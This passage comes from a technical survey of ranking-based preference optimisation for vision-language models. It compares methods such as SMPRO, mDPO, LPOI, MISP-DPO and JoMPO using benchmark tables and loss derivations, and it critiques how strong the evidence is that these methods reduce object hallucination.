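| Untuned | 418 | 80.8 | 61.7 | 90.7 | 81.4 |
| With SeVa | 424.6 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 81.3 |
| With SMPRO | 452 | 82.4 | 63.2 | 94.6 | 81.9 |

SMPRO has the best score in every column. The paper highlights its MME result, 34 points above the untuned model and 27.4 above SeVa, though that margin comes from a small number of questions. On MMBench, MMStar and AI2D, SMPRO gains between 0.5 and 1.6 points over the untuned model. Its LLaVA-Wild score rose by 3.9, but the model used as a judge may simply give higher scores to the fuller answers that the detail prompts encourage.

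MME cognition scores also vary a lot for reasons that are hard to see. In the same table, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 348.2 untuned, 305 after SeVa and 302.9 after RLAIF-V. SeVa therefore lowered this model's score by about 43 points, although it raised another model's by 6.6.

The comparison with SeVa doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss, because SMPRO also differs from SeVa in the number of answers, the prompts and the extra penalty. The training questions may differ too, since SeVa's original recipe used questions about text in pictures and the paper doesn't specify what the SeVa baseline was trained on.

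The paper introduces SMPRO partly as a remedy for hallucination but, more surprisingly, reports no scores on hallucination benchmarks such as POPE, AMBER or MMHal-Bench. We therefore can't tell from its results whether the trained model invents fewer objects.

### What the small model shows about groups

The 0.5-billion-parameter model served for experiments on the number of answers and groups. The last column counts the pairs that the loss compares.

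| Answers per group (clean / weak / strong) | MME cognition | LLaVA-Wild | Cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 240 | 74.2 | – |
| 3 / 6 / none | 238 | 74.2 | 18 |
| 1 / 2 / 2 | 243 | 74.4 | 8 |
| 2 / 2 / 2 | 247 | 74.5 | 12 |
| 3 / 3 / 3 | 254 | 74.9 | 27 |

With three groups, scores on both tests rose with the number of answers. The two-group run used nine answers, as many as the best run, but did no better than the untuned model. If this result holds up, extra answers don't help unless the loss also ranks some rejected answers below others.

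But the paper doesn't specify where the six rejected answers came from. If they combine the weak-noise and strong-noise answers, the two nine-answer runs used the same data and differed only in its order, which would be good evidence for having a third group. If all six came from the weakly distorted image, the runs also used different data, and the gain may come just from including very noisy images.

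The differences are small. The best run gained 14 points on a scale of 800, and the LLaVA-Wild scores all lie within 0.7 of each other. The paper's main results table gives 75.1 on LLaVA-Wild for what looks like the same 3/3/3 model that has 74.9 here. Each row is one training run, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gap between the two nine-answer runs is chance. Running three seeds per row would take little compute on a model this small.

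No run uses plain DPO on the same answers. The 27 cross-group pairs could go into the all-pairs loss, which needs no sorting network, steepness setting or particular list order. Mult-DPO's version for ordered groups would be another natural baseline. Either would take about as much compute as SMPRO.

### Earlier losses built on sorting

Two papers from October 2024 used differentiable sorting for preference alignment before SMPRO did, and one of them trained a VLM with the same kind of sorting network. SMPRO is therefore not the first work to use the technique this way, although Swetha and colleagues write that it is, to the best of their knowledge. Their narrower claim that SMPRO is the first self-supervised method to rank several groups with several good and bad answers may still be true.

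These papers also contain the comparisons that SMPRO lacks. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces DRPO, which sorts the answers with an odd-even network and partial swaps, then uses the permutation matrix to compute a smooth version of the ranking measure NDCG. DRPO also replaces DPO's scores with the average log-probability per token plus a margin that depends on rank.

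They trained two small Qwen models on Anthropic's dialogue data, using eight answers per prompt graded by a reward model. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. Each model won the following share of comparisons.

| Loss | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
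| Plackett-Luce | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Sorting network with cross-entropy | 29.0% | 49.4% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

The sorting network with cross-entropy is the relevant row for SMPRO because it uses SMPRO's loss without the groups. At both sizes, it did only slightly better than DPO on one pair and worse than DPO on all pairs. Repeated measurements vary by one to seven points, so all-pairs DPO's lead is fairly reliable at the larger size and less so at the smaller one.

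Zhou and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy does badly because it penalises a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. Replacing it with their smooth NDCG, while keeping DPO's scores, raised the smaller model's win rate from 29.0% to 38.3%. SMPRO's loss has a milder form of the same flaw. It ignores order inside a group, but it gives a mix-up between the two noisy groups as much weight as one between the clean and weak-noise groups, even though only the second involves answers that anyone would want the model to give.

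The result may not carry over to SMPRO, because the test used text models, full rankings from a reward model, and a different swap function. Ranking groups might suit cross-entropy better, since it removes the least certain comparisons. But this is the closest test there is, and it gives a reason to expect all-pairs DPO to be hard to beat.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the VLM Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback, a dataset of 80,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers came from different models, and GPT-4V graded them.

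| Loss | MME perception | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 1496.7 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 1548.1 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 1559.3 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| DRPO | 1581.1 | 56.2 | 48.6 |

Using all the pairs gave about 60% of DRPO's gain over one-pair DPO on MME perception, nearly half on MM-Vet and none on MMBench. If the same held for SMPRO's answers, a good part of its lead over SeVa would come from having more pairs.

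Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) found an even stronger effect of this kind in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. Their method, OPO, also trains on a smooth NDCG, but with DPO's scores and a different soft sort, NeuralSort. They trained Mistral-7B with eight answers per prompt, ranked by a reward model, and compared it with the same model after SFT only. A separate preference model judged the answers to held-out prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judged those on AlpacaEval.

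| Loss | Wins, preference model | Wins, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| DPO, all pairs | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| OPO | 85.0% | 87.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from using more than one pair. The choice of multi-pair loss made little difference, and OPO beat the simplest multi-pair method by less than one point on both tests. The results also support one side of the earlier disagreement, which found all-pairs DPO better than plain DPO.

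The rows of NeuralSort's matrix add up to 1 but its columns may not, so some answers can count more than others. Zhao and colleagues correct this with an extra rescaling step, and without it the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 64.3% to 57.3%. SMPRO's sorting network has the advantage of not needing this step.

In the other experiment, the trained model tended to get worse as they made their approximation of NDCG more exact. The likely reasons they give are that exact sorting has flat stretches where the gradient is zero and that it forces an order on answers that are nearly equal. A sorting network's steepness controls the same trade-off, so SMPRO's results probably depend on its steepness value, which the paper leaves out.

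## Ranking images while the answer stays fixed

A model can lower nearly all the losses described so far without using the image. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) tested for this shortcut by removing the images from 10,000 preference pairs and running DPO on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

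DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could account for. Still, the model gained nothing measurable from seeing them.

mDPO adds a comparison that a model can't get right from the text alone. It keeps the answer fixed, changes the image, and trains the model to give the answer a higher probability with the image that supports it. LPOI, MISP-DPO and JoMPO later extended this from two images to longer lists.

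### One answer, two pictures

Let $m_w$ be an image that supports the answer $y$ and $m_l$ one that supports it less well. The image-side loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(m_w,y)-s(m_l,y)\big), \qquad s(m,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)},$$

where $q$ is the question. If training makes the answer twice as likely whatever the image, both scores rise equally and the loss stays at $\log 2$. Only a change that depends on the image can lower it.

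The loss has the same form as DPO's, but DPO's derivation doesn't carry over because the normaliser $Z$ no longer cancels. The difference in reward between the two images also includes $\beta\log Z(m_w)-\beta\log Z(m_l)$, which is intractable, so the loss leaves it out. The loss therefore compares how much training has raised the answer's probability for each image, not how well each image fits the answer. It starts at $\log 2$ even if the reference model already tells the two images apart perfectly.

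Suppose a second kitchen photograph does contain a sink, and we mask the sink in a copy. The question is "Is there a sink in this picture?" and the fixed answer is "Yes". The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and two hypothetical training results.

| | Start | Hoped-for result | Displaced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", original photograph | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "Yes", sink masked | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
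| Score with the original | 0 | 0.010 | −0.069 |
| Score with the masked copy | 0 | −0.139 | −0.230 |
| Image-side loss | 0.693 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Anchor loss | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.728 |
| Sum of the two | 1.386 | 1.310 | 1.344 |

The image-side loss is slightly lower for the displaced result, even though that model gives the right answer half as often as before. Likelihood displacement is therefore possible here too. mDPO counters it with an anchor term,

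$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(m_w,y_w)-\delta\big),$$

with $\delta = 0$ by default. In the example, adding the anchor puts the hoped-for result ahead. Wang and colleagues describe the term as forcing the preferred answer's score to be positive, but it only pushes the score upwards, with a strength that fades as the score rises. This is close to adding a weak SFT term on the preferred answer.

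### mDPO: a cropped image and an anchor

The full mDPO loss adds the ordinary DPO loss, the image-side loss and the anchor with equal weights. The rejected image is a random crop of the original. Wang and colleagues trained each of two models on the same 10,000 pairs, once with DPO and once with mDPO. Coverage is the share of objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

| Model | Training | Descriptions naming an absent object (%) | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER coverage (%) |
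|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | Untuned | 43.0 | 2.11 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 44.3 | 2.28 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 27.0 | 2.96 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Untuned | 54.7 | 2.19 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 49.0 | 2.14 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 35.7 | 2.39 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage fell by 8 points, so part of its improvement came from mentioning fewer objects of any kind. LLaVA's coverage hardly changed, so its result is more convincing. Domain experts also compared MMHal-Bench answers from Bunny trained with mDPO and with plain DPO, and judged the mDPO answers as good or better in 89% of cases.

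About half of Bunny's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the 12 questions that contain a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Relying on the text harms answers most on such questions, so the gain fits the purpose of the method, but 12 questions is a small sample.

The image-side loss and the anchor seem to work best together. Adding only the anchor to DPO lowered the share of Bunny's descriptions that mention an absent object by 4.0 points, adding only the image-side loss lowered it by 10.0, and adding both lowered it by 17.3. The toy example suggests that this is because a model can easily reduce the image-side loss by making the right answer less likely, which the anchor penalises.

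### LPOI: covering an object step by step

A random crop may remove the object that the answer is about or leave it untouched. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) instead gradually covers a particular object to produce a ranked list of images for each preference pair.

1. Grounding DINO, the detector that HII-DPO also uses, looks for objects that the text mentions. The first choice is an object in the first sentence of the preferred answer, then one in the question, then one elsewhere in the answer.
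2. The program masks that object's bounding box and draws a red circle around the masked area to direct the model's attention there.
3. Another VLM, Idefics2-8B, checks whether the preferred answer still fits the picture. If it does, the program tries a different object.
4. The program makes the images in between. In a list of five, the mask covers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box, starting from the side nearest the edge of the picture.

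The Plackett-Luce loss, applied earlier to ranked answers, then trains the model to score the answer highest with the original image and lower at each step. LPOI adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss on the two answers and to mDPO's anchor.

At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the ranking loss on a list of five gives these pushes:

| Share of the object covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
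|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the answer's score | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |

The loss sensibly pushes hardest on the images at the two ends of the ranking, but the order it imposes in the middle is less sensible. A sink that is a quarter covered is still plainly a sink, so "There is a sink" is as true of the second image as of the first. The loss nevertheless requires a lower score for the second image. Ranked answers have the same problem when near-ties are forced into an order.

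The red circle could also give the model a shortcut. If only the masked images have one, the model can use it to tell them from the original. Adding the circle raised the MMHal-Bench score slightly, from 2.74 to 2.91, but nobody has tested a version that also circles the object in the original.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 pairs and ran DPO and mDPO on the same data. "Absent object", also called CHAIR_s, is the percentage of Object HalBench descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image.

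| | LLaVA-1.5-7B: absent object | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B: absent object | MMHal-Bench | Idefics2-8B: absent object | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 49.7 | 2.02 | 44.3 | 2.09 | 6.3 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 2.00 | 38.3 | 2.36 | 6.0 | 2.48 |
| mDPO | 30.7 | 2.40 | 33.3 | 2.50 | 7.3 | 2.80 |
| LPOI | 24.3 | 2.40 | 24.3 | 2.54 | 5.3 | 2.88 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model trained with LPOI named an absent object in 73 of 300 descriptions, compared with 92 for the model trained with mDPO. On MMHal-Bench, both models score 2.40 and have a hallucination rate of 59%. The gain is therefore mostly in naming objects, which is what the masking trains.

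The experiment on list length used Idefics2, which names few objects of any kind (its AMBER coverage is about 36%) and so leaves little room for improvement.

| List size | Absent object (%) | The same, out of 300 descriptions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.3 | 19 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 22 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 20 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 16 | 2.88 |

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues conclude that longer lists work better, but the evidence is weak. On object hallucination, lists of three and four did worse than no training, and the worst and best results differ by six descriptions. Another run with a list of three, trained on half the data for a different experiment, scored 5.7%. The MMHal-Bench scores are nearly identical.

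The ranking loss is a sum over ranking steps, so a longer list also makes the loss larger relative to the DPO and anchor terms, which keep the same size. At the start of training, the total upward push is 0.83 for a list of three and 1.57 for a list of five. A list of five therefore gives the image comparisons almost twice the weight, and a developer could get about the same weight with a list of three by doubling the ranking loss's coefficient.

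Ranking images alone doesn't seem to be enough. With 5,000 examples and lists of three images, Idefics2 trained with the ranking loss but without DPO or the anchor scored 2.50 on MMHal-Bench, below the untuned model's 2.62. With the full LPOI loss, it scored 2.74. On HallusionBench, plain DPO accounted for most of the gain, raising Idefics2's accuracy from 35.1% to 46.7%, while mDPO reached 48.5% and LPOI 49.8%.

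#### Equal training time

Longer lists take longer to train on. One pass over 5,000 examples took 2.2 hours with DPO, 4.0 hours with mDPO and 6.2 hours with LPOI's list of five. Reusing a shared prompt doesn't help because the model has to process a different image for every item in the list.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues therefore compared the methods at 20 hours each on one GPU, using Idefics2 and the same 5,000 examples.

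| Method | Passes over the data | Absent object (%) | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 | 6.0 | 2.29 |
| mDPO | 5 | 8.7 | 2.71 |
| LPOI, list of five | 3 | 5.3 | 2.81 |

LPOI still scored highest, but the faster methods made more passes over the same examples instead of training on more examples. Repetition may have hurt them, since DPO scored 2.29 after nine passes over 5,000 examples and 2.48 after three passes over 10,000. At the measured speed, three passes over 10,000 examples take mDPO about 24 hours, and that run scored 2.80, almost the same as LPOI after 20 hours.

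Three passes at 6.2 hours each take 18.6 hours, so the 20 hours also appear to leave out the Idefics2 check in step 3, which takes 5.3 hours per 10,000 examples. Skipping the check made little difference in the main experiment, where LPOI scored 2.86 on MMHal-Bench and 6.0% on absent objects without it, against 2.88 and 5.3% with it.

#### Human judges

The paper also reports a human evaluation with 80 image-question pairs, half from AMBER and half from Object HalBench. For each pair, three crowd workers saw two answers in random order, one from Idefics2 trained with LPOI and one from the same model trained with DPO or mDPO. They chose the more accurate answer or a tie, and the majority vote determined the result. Workers preferred LPOI's answers to both DPO's and mDPO's.

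The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was between 0.63 and 0.82. It was lower for the comparisons with mDPO, which suggests that those answers were harder to tell apart. Only about one in 15 of this model's descriptions names an absent object, so 40 pairs from Object HalBench would contain only a few such errors per method. The workers must have based most of their choices on something else, such as a wrong colour or a missing detail.

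### MISP-DPO: negatives from other photographs

All the images in an LPOI list are versions of one picture, and they differ only in how much of one object is visible. A description can also get the colour, layout or setting wrong. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* therefore takes three rejected images from the 118,000 training photographs of COCO, a standard image collection. Its method, MISP-DPO, tries to choose images that each differ from the original in a different way.

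1. CLIP turns the original image, each candidate image and the prompt into vectors. The method multiplies every entry of an image vector by every entry of the prompt vector, then subtracts the candidate's result from the original's.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences. This is a small network that must describe its input using only a few of its 128 internal units, which encourages each unit to stand for one recognisable kind of difference.
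3. Each candidate gets a score, the sum of two numbers scaled to at most 1. One is the error in rebuilding its difference, which is large for unusual differences. The other is the total activity of the units, which is large when the images differ a lot.
4. The method picks the highest-scoring candidate, then repeatedly adds the one with the best combination of a high score and a pattern of active units unlike those already picked.

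The loss is the sum of Softmax-DPO on images, which compares the original with the three rejected ones, and ordinary DPO on the two answers. For a photograph of a fruit cake, the method selected images of other cakes with different decorations, unrelated food such as sandwiches, and scenes where a cake was not the main subject.

The score does not check that the answer is wrong for the selected image. For example, another kitchen may also have a sink, and the loss would then lower the probability of a true answer. In reply to a reviewer, the developers said that people had lightly spot-checked the selected images and found them related to the original but visibly different.

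#### What importance sampling does

Ideally, the loss would compare the original with every candidate photograph, each weighted by its softmax share, but this takes far too much computation. Importance sampling estimates the weighted average from a few images drawn from a distribution $q$ that is easier to sample from. It multiplies each result by $p/q$, where $p$ is the true weight, to correct for drawing some images too often and others too rarely.

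During peer review, the developers added a proof that this estimate is correct on average. The proof assumes that images are drawn at random and that every image with a positive true weight can be selected. The published algorithm instead picks the top three by a fixed rule, so most images can't be selected. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm, and the method is better understood as Softmax-DPO with negatives chosen by that rule.

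#### Average gains

The experiments used about 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected individual segments of answers. The table gives the average percentage gain over the untuned model on nine measures from five benchmarks.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, no rejected images | 21.1 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| mDPO | 0.2 | −1.2 | 10.5 |
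| Three random COCO images | 22.2 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| Three chosen COCO images | 30.1 | 5.4 | 19.9 |

Compared with DPO, using three random images raised the average score by about one point on LLaVA and lowered it by more than four on each of the other two models. Using three selected images raised it on all three models, by 9.0, 1.5 and 6.8 points. Going by these averages, which images are used matters more than using several.

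The averages can mislead because they give equal weight to a percentage change on any measure. On LLaVA, about a third of the 30.1 average comes from one HallusionBench measure that doubled from 12.3 to 24.8. On the 3B model, the untuned WildVision reward is −0.1, which is too close to zero for a percentage change to be meaningful. Without that measure, the average gains on this model are about 4% for DPO, 5% for random images and 9% for chosen images. Random images then do slightly better than DPO instead of clearly worse, and chosen images still do best.

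On the 7B Qwen model, most of the gain is a drop in the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, from 18.1% to 11.5%. Plain DPO reached the same rate, 11 of 96 answers, without any rejected images.

mDPO's poor showing is surprising, since it beat DPO easily in its own paper and in LPOI's. The data may explain some of this. Pairs that differ only in a corrected detail give DPO fewer shortcuts of length and style, which leaves less for the image-side loss to fix. The mDPO run also used a different $\beta$ from the DPO run.

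#### What the reviews added

The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. One reviewer asked for experiments that isolate each component, and the developers included such experiments for the 3B model in their replies.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | HallusionBench, all answers | POPE | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.51 | 87.77 | 74.25 |
| Simple average instead of the ranking loss | 64.34 | 87.37 | 72.33 |
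| Random instead of chosen images | 64.98 | 87.52 | 72.00 |
| Loss on answers only | 63.45 | 85.43 | 71.66 |
| Loss on images only | 61.59 | 85.01 | 71.30 |

MMVP tests fine visual distinctions with pairs of images that CLIP can hardly tell apart. Replacing the ranking loss with a simple average over the three negatives lowered scores by 1.2 points on HallusionBench, 0.4 on POPE and 1.9 on MMVP.

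These differences are small and may not be reliable. Training with the answer-side loss alone should amount to plain DPO, but it scored 63.45 on HallusionBench and 85.43 on POPE, while the paper's own DPO run scored 65.19 and 87.42. On both tests, this gap is larger than the one between the runs with and without the ranking loss. The reviewer also asked for variation across random seeds, which the reply doesn't include.

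The MMVP scores also differ between sources. The preprint gives 74.25 for random images and 72.00 for chosen ones, but the replies to reviewers swap the two. A summary of the conference version also gives 74.25 for chosen images, so the preprint's table probably reversed the numbers. The swap changes the 3B model's average gains by less than half a point, but it determines whether choosing the images helped or hurt on MMVP.

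According to the replies, training takes about 2.6 seconds per example for DPO, 3.1 for mDPO and 3.6 for MISP-DPO. Choosing the images takes another 33 minutes on one GPU, done once before training. MISP-DPO takes 38% longer than DPO, which looks low for a method that scores five image-answer combinations per example instead of two. LPOI with a list of four also scores five, and it took 2.4 times as long as DPO. The gap may come from fixed overhead in the MISP-DPO software that makes DPO itself slow.

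Reviewers also disputed MISP-DPO's claim to be the first method with several rejected images, since LPOI had already appeared. The developers answered that LPOI's images are all variants of one picture, while theirs come from an open collection and differ in meaning. The conference abstract still calls MISP-DPO the first framework with "multiple, semantically diverse negative images", which is defensible only if the claim rests on the images being semantically diverse.

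At a reviewer's request, the developers compared MISP-DPO with SymMPO, the method of Liu, Song and colleagues, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both had a hallucination rate of 32.29% on MMHal-Bench. SymMPO had the higher overall score there, 3.61 to 3.51, while MISP-DPO scored higher on POPE, 83.94 to 81.25. On SEED-Bench, MISP-DPO scored 66.26 on LLaVA, compared with 65.91 for random images and 64.05 for the untuned model. The Qwen models' scores hardly changed.

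### JoMPO: two pictures and two answers

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, object to using damaged images as negatives because a model can learn to spot the damage, such as a crop or added noise, without learning anything about the content. Their method, JoMPO, uses two intact photographs that look alike but differ in a detail, such as whether there are two flowers or one, and each photograph has its own correct answer.

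For the answer "There are two flowers", JoMPO ranks three contexts: the matching image first, no image second and the other photograph last. The missing image goes in the middle because a model without evidence should be less confident than one that sees two flowers, but more confident than one that sees a single flower. A Plackett-Luce loss trains this order. The full loss has four parts:

- DPO on the two-flower photograph, with "two flowers" preferred.
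- DPO on the one-flower photograph, with "one flower" preferred.
- The ranking of the three contexts for the answer "two flowers".
- The same ranking for "one flower", with the two photographs swapped.

All four parts need only six scores, one for each answer in each context.

Each answer is right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so a text shortcut that favours one answer regardless of the image raises the total loss. Suppose the model raises the score of "two flowers" by 1 relative to "one flower" whatever the picture shows. The DPO loss on the first photograph falls from 0.693 to 0.313, as it would in ordinary DPO, but the loss on the second rises from 0.693 to 1.313. The total therefore rises from 1.386 to 1.626.

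It also reduces the problem of the missing normaliser. The term that the image-side comparison leaves out has opposite signs for the two answers, so it cancels when we add the two gaps between the photographs.

#### Finding the photographs

Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million images from five public collections. They kept pairs that are nearly identical by CLIP similarity (above 0.95) but different by DINOv2 similarity (below 0.6). DINOv2 is trained on images without captions and keeps more visual detail than CLIP. GPT-4o then classified the main difference in each pair, such as colour, number or direction, and wrote a question with an answer for each image. People lightly checked the classifications. The dataset, VTC, has 5,025 examples, of which 1,745 are about colour and appearance and only 91 are about an object's state.

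LLaVA encodes images with CLIP, so its own vision encoder has difficulty telling apart the two images in each of these pairs. That makes the pairs informative, but the language model may also be trained in opposite directions on nearly identical inputs. Kim and Yoon first run two epochs of SFT that also adjust the vision encoder and the projector, which may help the model distinguish the images before JoMPO training.

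#### Results

The paper trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data with three losses.

| | Descriptions naming an absent object (%) | Share of named objects that are absent (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.7 | 15.9 | 2.01 |
| DPO | 28.3 | 14.6 | 2.42 |
| DPO plus a cropped rejected image | 26.0 | 13.6 | 2.43 |
| JoMPO | 12.3 | 6.9 | 2.77 |

In the first two columns, DPO halved the share of bad descriptions but hardly changed the error rate per object, so its descriptions probably just named fewer objects. JoMPO reduced both, and more than halved the error rate per object, which is better evidence that the model reads the picture more accurately. With the 13B model, the share of bad descriptions was 51.0% untuned, 36.0% with DPO and 13.0% with JoMPO.

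No row shows the model after SFT alone, so some of the improvement over the untuned model may come from SFT. JoMPO also isn't always ahead of methods trained on other data. OPA-DPO, trained on 4,800 pairs, had a similar share of bad descriptions on Object HalBench (13.0%) and a much lower hallucination rate on AMBER (12.9% against JoMPO's 20.8%), but it mentioned fewer of the real objects (45.7% against 58.9%).

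Removing the ranking from JoMPO raised the AMBER hallucination rate from 20.8% to 24.0% and lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 2.77 to 2.61. Removing the symmetry raised the AMBER rate only to 21.3% but lowered the MMHal-Bench score further, to 2.55. Removing both gave 25.5% and 2.36, so both parts seem to contribute.

On general tests, JoMPO gained 1.8 points on MM-Vet and 3.0 on MMVP but lost 4.8 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many of which have no image. The developers' dataset resembles MMVP, since both use image pairs that CLIP confuses and the same nine types of difference. Kim and Yoon attribute the ScienceQA loss to the focus on visual detail. The ranking also trains directly on what the model does without an image, which could disturb its answers to text-only questions.

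On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, JoMPO cut the AMBER hallucination rate from 54.5% to 23.5%, but coverage fell from 72.1% to 62.0%. The MMHal-Bench score rose only from 3.26 to 3.43.

### Better negatives or more of them?

The clearest evidence that the choice of image matters comes from experiments with only one rejected image. Wang and colleagues tried four kinds of rejected image with the Bunny model.

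| Rejected image | Descriptions naming an absent object (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| A random other image | 40.7 | 2.81 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7 | 2.92 |
| MoCo's mix of distortions | 32.3 | 2.82 |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0 | 2.96 |

Adding a random image did not reduce object hallucination below the 40.3% that DPO reached with only the anchor. A random image is too easy to reject because the answer usually has nothing to do with it. Replacing it with the best crop removed 41 bad descriptions out of 300, compared with a difference of six between LPOI's shortest and longest lists, though Bunny also had far more errors to remove than Idefics2.

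Wang and colleagues describe the best crop as holding too little visual information to support the answer, which suggests that it keeps at most a fifth of the picture. But Kim and Yoon describe it as preserving most of the picture.

Kim and Yoon ran a similar comparison on LLaVA and found much smaller differences. With one rejected image and no ranking, models trained with carefully matched photographs scored 2.44 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.42 for crops, 2.39 for noisy and black images, and 2.35 for random images, which were again the worst. This suggests that JoMPO's gains depend on how the loss uses the matched photographs, including the second answer that each pair makes possible.

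Similarity alone isn't a good rule for choosing negative images. When the negatives were the three COCO images most similar to the original, the 3B model scored 4.20 on MMHal-Bench, the same as the untuned model, against 4.61 with the images MISP-DPO selects. A very similar photograph may also support the answer, in which case it isn't a negative. Replacing one of MISP-DPO's three images with a noisy copy of the original lowered the score only slightly, to 4.56.

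They also varied the number of images. One or two chosen negatives did worse than three, more than three brought no further gain, and five lowered the HallusionBench score. A reviewer asked why extra images should hurt when the method selects for diversity. They replied that two or three images already cover the main ways a photograph can differ from the original, so later ones repeat them and add noise.

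None of these experiments fully separates the effect of which images are chosen from the effect of how many are used. LPOI changes both, replacing mDPO's random crop with a targeted mask and using several rejected images instead of one. Its shortest list has three images. Testing a list of two, the original and the fully masked image, would show how much of LPOI's lead over mDPO comes from the mask alone. A reviewer of MISP-DPO asked for a similar test, comparing the ways of choosing images with one negative each. The developers declined, saying their method is designed for three negatives.

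## Ranked captions: a direct test of lists against single pairs

LPOI and SMPRO each changed the training examples along with the loss, so it is hard to tell how much of their gains came from ranking. A cleaner test would train with every loss on the same lists of answers, in an order nobody could reasonably dispute.

Judges don't always rank answers consistently. In *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (an MLLM is a VLM), Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people compare three models' answers two at a time. In about 14% of cases, the verdicts formed a loop instead of a consistent order. With GPT-4V as a judge, the rate was 11%. Random verdicts would form a loop 25% of the time, so both judges did better than chance but were still unreliable.

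Some answers also have no right order. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) give the example of an empty table, for which "A bowl of fruit on a table" and "A pitcher of water on a table" are both wrong and neither is clearly worse. They therefore write the captions so that the order is known in advance.

### Adding one error at a time

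The method starts from a video and the captions that people wrote for it.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, writes a long, detailed caption from the video and the human captions.
2. A program uses parts of speech and keywords to work out which types of visual error could apply to this caption, then picks one type at random.
3. Claude introduces an error of that type and keeps everything else, including earlier errors. It can refuse if the type doesn't fit.
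4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new caption.

A chain of five captions might start with "A woman in a red apron slices two onions on a wooden board". Each later caption keeps the earlier changes and adds one. The apron becomes blue in the second, the two onions become three in the third, the onions become carrots in the fourth, and the board becomes glass in the fifth.

Each caption repeats every error in the previous one and adds another, so ranking them doesn't require deciding whether a wrong colour is worse than a wrong number. The captions also have nearly the same length and phrasing, which removes most of the stylistic shortcuts a model could learn.

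People inspected 100 chains and found that 89 kept their order. In eight of the other 11, the original caption already contained a mistake, so only three failures came from the corruption steps. The dataset has 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections, PE-Video and MSR-VTT.

### What each loss learns from a chain

Blume and colleagues compared SFT on the top caption with three preference losses. DPO used captions 1 and 2. The one-against-many loss compared caption 1 with all the others, which is the same as Softmax-DPO. The full-ranking loss applied Plackett-Luce to the whole ranking.

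The chain makes it easy to see what a model learns from each preference loss. "Two onions" appears in captions 1 and 2 of the example, and "three" in the rest. If we ignore how earlier words affect later ones, the push towards "two" is the sum of the pushes on captions 1 and 2. The table gives these sums at the start of training, when all scores are zero, and includes a second DPO pair for comparison.

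| Loss | "red", not "blue" | "two", not "three" | "onions", not "carrots" | "wooden", not "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on captions 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on captions 1 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Caption 1 against the rest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Full ranking | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.28 |

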